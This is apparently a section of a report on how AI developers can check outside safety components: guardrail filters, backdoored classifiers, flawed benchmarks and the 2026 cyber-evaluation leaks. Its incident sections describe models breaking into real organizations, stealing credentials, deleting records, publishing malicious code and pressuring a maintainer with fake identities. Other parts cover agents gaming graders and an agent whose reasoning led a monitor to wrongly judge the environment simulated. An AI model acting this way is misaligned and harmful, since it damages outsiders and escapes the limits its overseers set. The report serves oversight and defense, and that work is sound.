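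General-purpose models had a larger lead in an earlier version of the benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that asking such a model whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialized filters on the market. In the newer test, the best specialized filters match the general-purpose models on plainly harmful content, and specialized filters typically run about five times faster.

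*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were newly written and the rest were public. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, while nearly all the new ones were harmful, so the overall scores need to be compared with care. For harmful prompts alone, the published totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and roughly a third of the new ones, so its drop is real. The same calculation shows no clear drop for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which caught about a fifth of the public harmful prompts and between a fifth and a quarter of the new ones, even though its overall score fell by 26 points. Young also acknowledges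 a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

A filter's documented scope also matters. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined about 200 items from each of seven existing datasets, and roughly half the items were harmful. On the same items, dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside their documented scope. Overall accuracy can also hide whether a filter flags too much or too little. One general-purpose model flagged 85% of harmless items, while another missed 54% of harmful ones.

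The same filter can get very different results in different tests. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 35.5% of harmful prompts at a fixed false-positive rate in *ExpGuard*, and 21.8% in Young's study. A developer cannot tell from these figures what the filter would catch on its own service.

Outsiders can compare closed products in this way too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) covers 19 guardrails, including services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and uses only their verdicts. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, so a developer that buys a closed filter should get written permission to attack it.

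### Why each side holds back test items

A large drop in performance on unfamiliar prompts may mean that the filter learned from the public test items, although Young could not prove this and the drop may have other causes. The developer can reduce the risk of the filter learning the test items by using its own test set and keeping it secret from the supplier. It can report the number of errors in each category of harm but withhold the failed items, because the supplier could train on them. If the supplier needs examples to fix a fault, the developer can release a few and write replacements.

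Keeping test items secret is hardest when the filter runs on the supplier's servers, because every test reveals an item to the supplier. Mixing test items with ordinary traffic makes them harder to recognize, but the supplier could still record everything. The developer may want to reserve some items for a single use in important decisions, such as whether to accept a major new release.

The supplier needs a private test set too, because its engineers have to compare versions of the filter on items they didn't use for training. If the developer had these items, it might choose a threshold that happened to suit them, and a leak would show attackers what the filter looks for. The two sets also reflect different knowledge, since the supplier knows the harm and the developer knows its users. If a filter does well on the supplier's items and badly on the developer's, the traffic may differ from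 what the supplier expected, or one side's labels may be wrong, as also happens in benchmarks for AI models.

The source of test items can bias the result even if nobody leaks them. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small model from the French company Mistral led by a wide margin, with about 97% detection. Another Mistral model had generated the synthetic test items. When the researchers used a model from outside the comparison to reword those items, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. A developer that generates its test set with a single model may therefore favour filters from the same family.

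### Hidden behaviour that testing cannot find

A dishonest supplier could add a backdoor to the filter, a secret way of changing its verdict. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a client who hires an outside company to train a classifier cannot rule out a backdoor by testing. Anyone with the secret key can get the verdict they want by slightly altering an input, while to everyone else the classifier looks like an honestly trained one.

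One of the result's two versions covers any classifier and a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. Under that assumption, no tester with feasible computing power can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor, because the inputs that trigger it almost never occur by chance.

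The other version covers a tester who has the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, about lattices and about finding sparse patterns in noisy data, are too hard to solve. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and doesn't extend to the large language models behind many current guardrails. Disclosing the weights might still help a tester find a backdoor in those models, whereas more black-box testing would not. The theorem shows what a supplier could do and is not evidence that any supplier has done it.

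Some obvious remedies for backdoors are unreliable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to the input can disable a backdoor, but only if the developer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without first being detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add 70 and 25, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks for 70 + 40 and 25 − 40. The program returns 110 and −15, and the user asks it to add those. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, because the program's author cannot predict which questions the user will ask.

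The method needs only black-box access and doesn't assume the supplier is honest. But the correct answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function. Nobody has such an equation for whether a message is harmful, so the technique isn't yet a practical defence for text filters. Its inventors call their results preliminary.

A newer reply concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the hidden trigger rule of such a backdoor, because training that teaches the model the rule can also teach it to the defender. The defender needs the full weights and as many labelled examples, including triggers, as the attacker used. The result could help a supplier whose training data an outsider has poisoned. It offers little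 to the buyer of a sealed filter, who has neither weights nor triggers, and it doesn't cover a supplier who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

The developer can also run a second filter from an unrelated supplier. A trigger for the first filter gives no special control over the second, unless the suppliers cooperate. The second filter can still unintentionally miss the same requests as the first. If one misses 5% of harmful requests and the other 10%, both would miss the same 0.5% if their errors were independent. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows only the safe bound, which is the smaller of the two rates, or 5%. Filters do share weaknesses. Of the 19 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested, 17 caught fewer than half of the prompts in one disguised family. The developer should therefore send the same items to both filters and count the joint misses. The 3/n bound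 applies directly to that count. The developer should also expect more false alarms, up to the sum of the two filters' false-alarm rates.

Finally, the developer can limit what the filter can do. It can run the filter without network access, so it can't send data out, and accept only a verdict and a score in a fixed format. This also protects against accidental faults. Two of the guardrails in Young's study answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses. Software that discards everything except the verdict would stop such text from reaching a user. If the filter can add a block but never cancel one from another safeguard, a trigger that forces "allow" leaves the developer with the same protection it would have had without the filter. A dishonest supplier could still force wrongful blocks, though users would probably notice and complain.

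## How does a developer check that an outside evaluation measures what it claims?

A broken evaluation returns a score that looks like any other, whereas a broken filter eventually draws complaints from users. The developer therefore has to test the evaluation before relying on it.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound evaluation. A model should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the evaluation is meant to measure. The grader should report success if and only if the model completed the task. These conditions can fail because of faults in the task's instructions, the reference answer, the grader, the harness, or the environment in which the model works.

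### Checks for each part

The simplest check is to run a known-good solution through the whole evaluation. If it fails, the environment, the grader or the solution has a fault. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that website changes since the release of OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, had broken 13 of its 46 web-browser tasks and lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Rerunning known-good solutions every few months would catch this kind of decay but miss a grader that accepts only those solutions, so someone who hasn't seen them should write a second correct solution for each task.

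A developer can test whether a grader is too lenient by giving it deliberately wrong answers. In τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests, some tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these as passed if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark for attacking websites, the grader treated the word SLEEP in a database log as proof of one kind of attack, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5%.

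The developer can run a version of this check even when the test items are secret. It replaces its model with a dummy program that returns an empty reply to every request, then looks at the score. If the score is well above zero, the supplier should explain why.

A dummy program won't find every shortcut, because some take effort to exploit. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password and score 100% while doing none of the jobs. A grader can also rely on the wrong evidence. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), MedAgentBench grades a change to a medical record by checking the request the agent sent, not the resulting record.

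Repeated runs show how much of a score is noise and can reveal faults in the harness. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on the mathematics benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that Epoch marked 21 of 290 problems wrong for a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because the connection to the model kept failing. The model scored only 10%, so the lost problems could have mattered. Epoch also raised its limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold after newer models increasingly reached it. A developer should ask for separate counts of wrong answers and of runs that ended in an error or at a limit.

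Reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, turns up faults that the task files don't show. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit eight benchmarks twice, once from the task files alone and once with transcripts as well. On average, the audit without transcripts found only 53% of the major faults that the audit with transcripts found.

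Finally, experts can review a random sample of tasks. The rule of three applies here as it does to filters, so if they find no faults in 60 tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all tasks are faulty.

### What checklists and automated audits found

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how a benchmark reports its results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the grading of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. Some builders of new benchmarks now use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses a separate agent for grading and reports the variation between runs, and notes that the benchmark lacks a human baseline.

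Software can now do part of this checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to look for contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. Wang and colleagues ran a similar tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of the nine fields, at 42.2%. About half the faults in that field concerned grading, which is harder there because many answers are open-ended and another model has to judge them.

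These rates are probably somewhat too high. People who reviewed 56 of the tool's major findings by hand judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. The tool also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. A developer could use such a tool to decide which tasks its experts should read first.

### Three large audits

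SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in open-source software. The grader runs software tests that the model can't see. OpenAI made this set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older tasks and discarding the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company later found many faults in the tasks it had kept.

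The audit, published in February, covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, one task required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions had left out.

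The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are likely to be concentrated among tasks that models fail. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit also left out the tasks that o3 reliably passed, so it would have missed overly lenient tests there. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes.

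OpenAI had a stake in the result, since tests that reject correct answers lower its models' scores. But it was criticizing a benchmark it had made, and it reported that its own GPT-5.2 had been trained on some of the answers.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* attributes to the company Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get this closer review, so the counts leave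 out any faults the filter missed.

By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the models must have passed some broken ones. This is partly because the tasks OpenAI counted as broken included some whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

OpenAI's models compete on SWE-bench Pro too, so outside evidence is useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had audited the whole set said 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. They had reported the problem to the maintainers and received no reply.

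Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a mostly secret set of original problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A full human review followed. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

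The figure is fairly credible because Epoch had little to gain from publishing one so high, but outsiders can't check the corrected problems that remain secret. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a digital agency, reports that all scores rose and the ranking of models hardly changed. The stable ranking would reassure a developer that only wants to compare models, but it would not help one whose safety rules call for extra safeguards at a fixed score.

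### One model, two harnesses

An evaluation with sound tasks can still give very different scores under different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disputed the 7.8% score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company read the model's attempts and found two causes of the low score in the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters.

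When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had it summarize long games, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and sells the interface that offers both settings, but ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's newer model, published on the same day in September. At its best reasoning setting for each harness, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. With both harnesses at the maximum reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

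ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The standard one makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same minimal interface, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Problems arise when people compare scores across the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The comparable score for Astra was 62.7%.

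For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because attackers will also use whatever settings work best. But a developer that wants its model to look less dangerous has little reason to complain about a harness that lowers the model's score. The supplier and developer should therefore agree on the settings before the first run and publish them with the score.

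### Secret test items

OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in the two coding benchmarks because the tasks were public, but this also meant the tasks could end up in training data. In its February audit, OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce reference fixes or details of the task descriptions for some tasks. Keeping tasks secret reduces this risk, but it also lets fewer people notice mistakes.

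Suppliers and developers can choose between several compromises, or combine them:

| Arrangement | What the developer can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public sample, hidden remainder | Format, difficulty and grading, on the sample | The hidden items may have other faults |
| Hold-out set that the developer never sees | Whether its model does worse on unseen items | Small sets give noisy comparisons |
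| Review by a third party | The share of faulty items, as the reviewer reports it | One more party could leak the items |
| Disclosure after retirement | Every item, and the old scores | The release decision has already been made |

FrontierMath combines the first two. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 remaining problems. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see them and most of their solutions. Epoch may test any company's model on these problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement.

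The Decoder reported that OpenAI promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that a written promise would be worth more because breaking it would carry a greater legal risk.

The hold-out set offers some evidence that doesn't depend on the promise. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier. If its models had learned these solutions, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, the figures were 25% and 55%. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

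This is weak evidence of good behaviour. The easier tiers have only 53 held-out solutions, so a gap of less than about 15 points could be due to chance, and the test would miss a modest advantage from training. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty.

Held-out problems can still reach the developer during testing. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how Epoch tested an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with the usual connection. This sent the held-out problems to OpenAI's servers. A cryptographic commitment could show that the supplier didn't change the problems later, but it wouldn't keep them from the developer during the test.

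OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems, yet many errors remained until Epoch's review in 2026. Third-party review might have found them sooner. In the three large audits, no third party reviewed secret items, since OpenAI's engineers read public tasks and Epoch reviewed its own items.

Faulty items can still reveal memorization. A model that gives the wrong answer listed in a faulty key, or picks the required function name when the instructions don't mention it, has probably seen the solution. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. A supplier could plant a few such items and leave them out of the score.

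Another way to avoid the dilemma is to use problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak. Epoch now does this in a separate collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, where a program checks each proposed solution. Epoch charges for access to these programs and promises to offer it on equal terms, with no exclusive deals like the one it made with OpenAI. The method only works for questions whose answers a computer can check without knowing them in advance, which excludes most tests of whether a model behaves safely.

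## Why did outside cyber test environments reach the open internet in 2026?

A cyber test environment has to measure what a model can do to a network and keep the model inside that network. In the summer of 2026, three AI developers disclosed that environments from one supplier, the security company Irregular, had failed to contain their models. Irregular had intended to cut the environments off from the internet, and the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. But the environments could reach the internet, and some of the models broke into the systems of real organizations. This is the best-documented case so far of AI developers relying on an outside component that neither side had checked well enough.

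Irregular was an established supplier. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government. Because several developers used the same supplier, one fault could affect them all.

### How the fault came to light

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. During these tests, developers switch off the usual safeguards against hacking to find out what the model could do without them.

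On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from one of its own isolated test environments through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded by searching its own cyber evaluations for signs of internet access. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

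Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organizations on 27 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there. Meta confirmed a similar incident in the first week of August, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

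Anthropic's count turned out to be too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, the company noticed a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because Claude might share the blind spots of the models under review.

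| Claude model | Runs | Consequences for outsiders | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model took credentials and user data from a company whose domain matched the fictional target's name, and deleted records | July |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | A malicious software package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems; the model then got into a security company's database | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | July |
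| Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | The model broke into third-party systems | August |

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that Anthropic had relied too much on their stated beliefs. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and added stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

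### Which check would have caught it?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But the internet connection was open in every affected run, whether or not the model used it, so testing the connection was much more likely to reveal the fault than looking for misbehaviour.

A connection test is easy to run. Before the evaluation starts, a small program inside the environment tries to reach several outside addresses, and the evaluation goes ahead only if every attempt fails. Such a test in January would probably have exposed the fault six months before Anthropic found it. But the test has to cover every machine and every route out, including software downloads and domain-name lookups. Anthropic reports that the machines Claude accessed during the exercise had live internet access,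 so a test run only from the model's starting point might have missed some openings. A connection test also would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because that environment was closed until the models found a way out.

Anthropic blames the open connection on both a "misunderstanding" between the companies and a "misconfiguration", which are different faults. If Irregular thought the exercise allowed internet access and Anthropic thought it didn't, an assumption-and-guarantee contract would have exposed the disagreement. If both thought the connection was closed and somebody had set it wrongly, comparing their written assumptions would have missed the error. Irregular's account fits either explanation. The company writes that it made internet access available unintentionally, but it also argues that some realistic tests need controlled access, and it promises to document each exercise's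 set-up more clearly with customers. A developer can guard against both faults by comparing documents first and then testing the running environment.

Reading transcripts was a less reliable way to find the fault. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9^6) of including at least one of the six affected runs. The reviewer would also have had to recognize the problem. Irregular points out that logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, and that ordinary security tools flag the legitimate ones too. In an environment meant to be sealed, a much simpler check is whether the model contacted any outside address.

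Live monitoring could have limited the damage, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents afterwards. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the hacking classifiers from one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents found in July. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic was testing its own tools on incidents it already knew about, but the miss is still a good reason to give monitors the network records as well as the model's reasoning.

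A better check of company names would have prevented some of the break-ins. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but it missed this domain, which it describes as not widely known. An automatic lookup would probably have found it. Irregular could also have used an ending such as .test, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, though a model might take that as a sign that it was being tested. Neither measure would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package or the research model from scanning thousands of other targets.

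Two of the three incidents found in July began when Claude had trouble reaching its intended target and looked elsewhere. The simplest check for any evaluation is to run a known-good solution through it, which would have revealed the problem if the target was offline. But Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, so checks that need a person are hard to repeat before each batch unless somebody automates them.

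### An open connection by design

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet connection open in its own tests of advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

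In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

A connection test would have found nothing wrong, since the network worked as the institute intended. The problem was in the instructions, which, according to OpenAI, listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute had expected them to use it to download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led an agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also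 misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of the institute's runs, compared with Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open access. The institute's runs also influenced one another, because one agent left messages, accounts and other material on a public website, where later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left behind. To keep its results independent, an evaluator that tests several companies' models with internet access must also prevent the runs from affecting one another outside its own network.

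The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The team was using general security monitoring, not a system built to watch the evaluation live. The institute now plans to add live monitoring and finer network controls, and to require a justification each time it allows internet access.

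Anthropic has changed what it requires of outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking must now commit to:

- keeping the environment offline by default, apart from the connection to the model, and verifying this before every evaluation
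- letting the model probe the environment for weaknesses under close human supervision
- confirming that every task has a solution
- monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and ending any run that goes out of bounds.

Testers must also state the limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while "You should not access the internet" still applies. But instructions alone are weak protection. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, the two newer models it tested took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of cases, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

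### What Irregular disclosed

Irregular published its own account in August. It said it had disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the relevant logs and ensured that the affected parties were notified, and it promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said Irregular had also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

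Irregular's account left out the total number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complaining that an outside reader could not test anything in the account. Irregular argued that the disclosures were not materially separate incidents because they came from a single evaluation scenario. Woodward replied that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. Irregular's claim also appears to conflict with Anthropic's report, in which each of the three incidents found in July involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether the fault had affected customers other than the three known ones.

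Woodward also objected that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that somebody registers a new domain after the test is designed. These call for different remedies. Repeating the name check before each run would catch a newly registered domain, but if the original check couldn't find obscure domains, repeating it would miss them again. The Record's article also made a less fair criticism, that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the affected third parties. Irregular wrote in its post that they were notified.

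An independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could settle some of these questions. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. It would also need Irregular's records to establish how the connection came to be open. METR runs agent evaluations itself, and an initial scan of those found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, according to METR (2026).

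By early December 2026, neither the findings of the investigation of the hacking incidents nor Irregular's white paper appeared to be public. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November about the use of AI to speed up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

### Run records and notice of past faults

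Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it did not identify every run with internet access. A short record of each run's configuration could have shown which runs had access. The table outlines what such a record might contain.

| Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the environment's files and settings | Which other runs used the faulty version? |
| Agreed network setting, and the result of a connection test at the start | Was the environment really offline? |
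| Outside addresses the model contacted | Did it use the connection, and who may have suffered damage? |
| Exact instructions to the model | Which limits did they state? |
| Model version, and the safeguards switched off | Whose model was it, and what could it do? |

The record needs both the agreed setting and the test result. For Anthropic's seven affected runs, a record of only the agreed setting would presumably have listed "no internet access", which was false. Some software already makes part of such a record easy to produce. METR's guide to Hawk, its evaluation system, shows how users declare the level of isolation and the outside hosts a model may reach.

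Keeping these records doesn't require either side to disclose model weights, full transcripts or the solution to the exercise. The supplier can search the records across all its customers and tell each one only about its own runs. The outside addresses need more careful handling because they may identify victims.

Records are of little use to a developer if the supplier doesn't have to report faults. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem within two days of hearing from Anthropic, but a contract could give developers a right to such notice. The duty to notify should apply once either side finds a fault that may have affected past runs, even if nobody has found any damage yet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. The right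 to notice should also last long after the evaluation ends, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

Late notice is useful even when no outsider was harmed. A model with unexpected internet access may have downloaded tools it wasn't supposed to have during the test, or spent hours on the wrong target. Its score may therefore be wrong, and the developer may already have relied on that score when deciding whether to release the model.

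The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heard similar concerns at a workshop in May 2026, before the Irregular incidents became public. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. The workshop report also stresses the importance of keeping detailed records of models, infrastructure and dependence on third parties.

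### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence" here refers to cutting-edge AI systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test AI models.

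The agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that violate its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Implicit limits matter in the UK case because the institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a second category, the near-miss, which is an event that creates a foreseeable risk of an incident. An open connection in a supposedly sealed environment would probably qualify even if no model had used it. If somebody had found the connection and reported it as a near-miss, Irregular's customers could have learned about it before any break-in.

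Several of the practices address the weaknesses in Irregular's environments. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should allow connections only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, and have independent outsiders assess their controls. They should also attack those controls themselves before relying on them. After an incident, they should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work before restarting any agents. These checks would also be useful before an ordinary run if the supplier has changed the environment or the developer is testing a more capable model.

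The definition refers to "the operator", but Anthropic's instructions and Irregular's network together determined what the models could do. The supplier and the developer therefore still have to agree on who tests the connection, who watches the run and who can stop it.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices neglect the organizations that agents break into. The eighth practice calls for coordination with affected parties, but the guidance is voluntary, so it gives those organizations no right to learn what happened.

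## Can secure hardware show that the agreed component ran?

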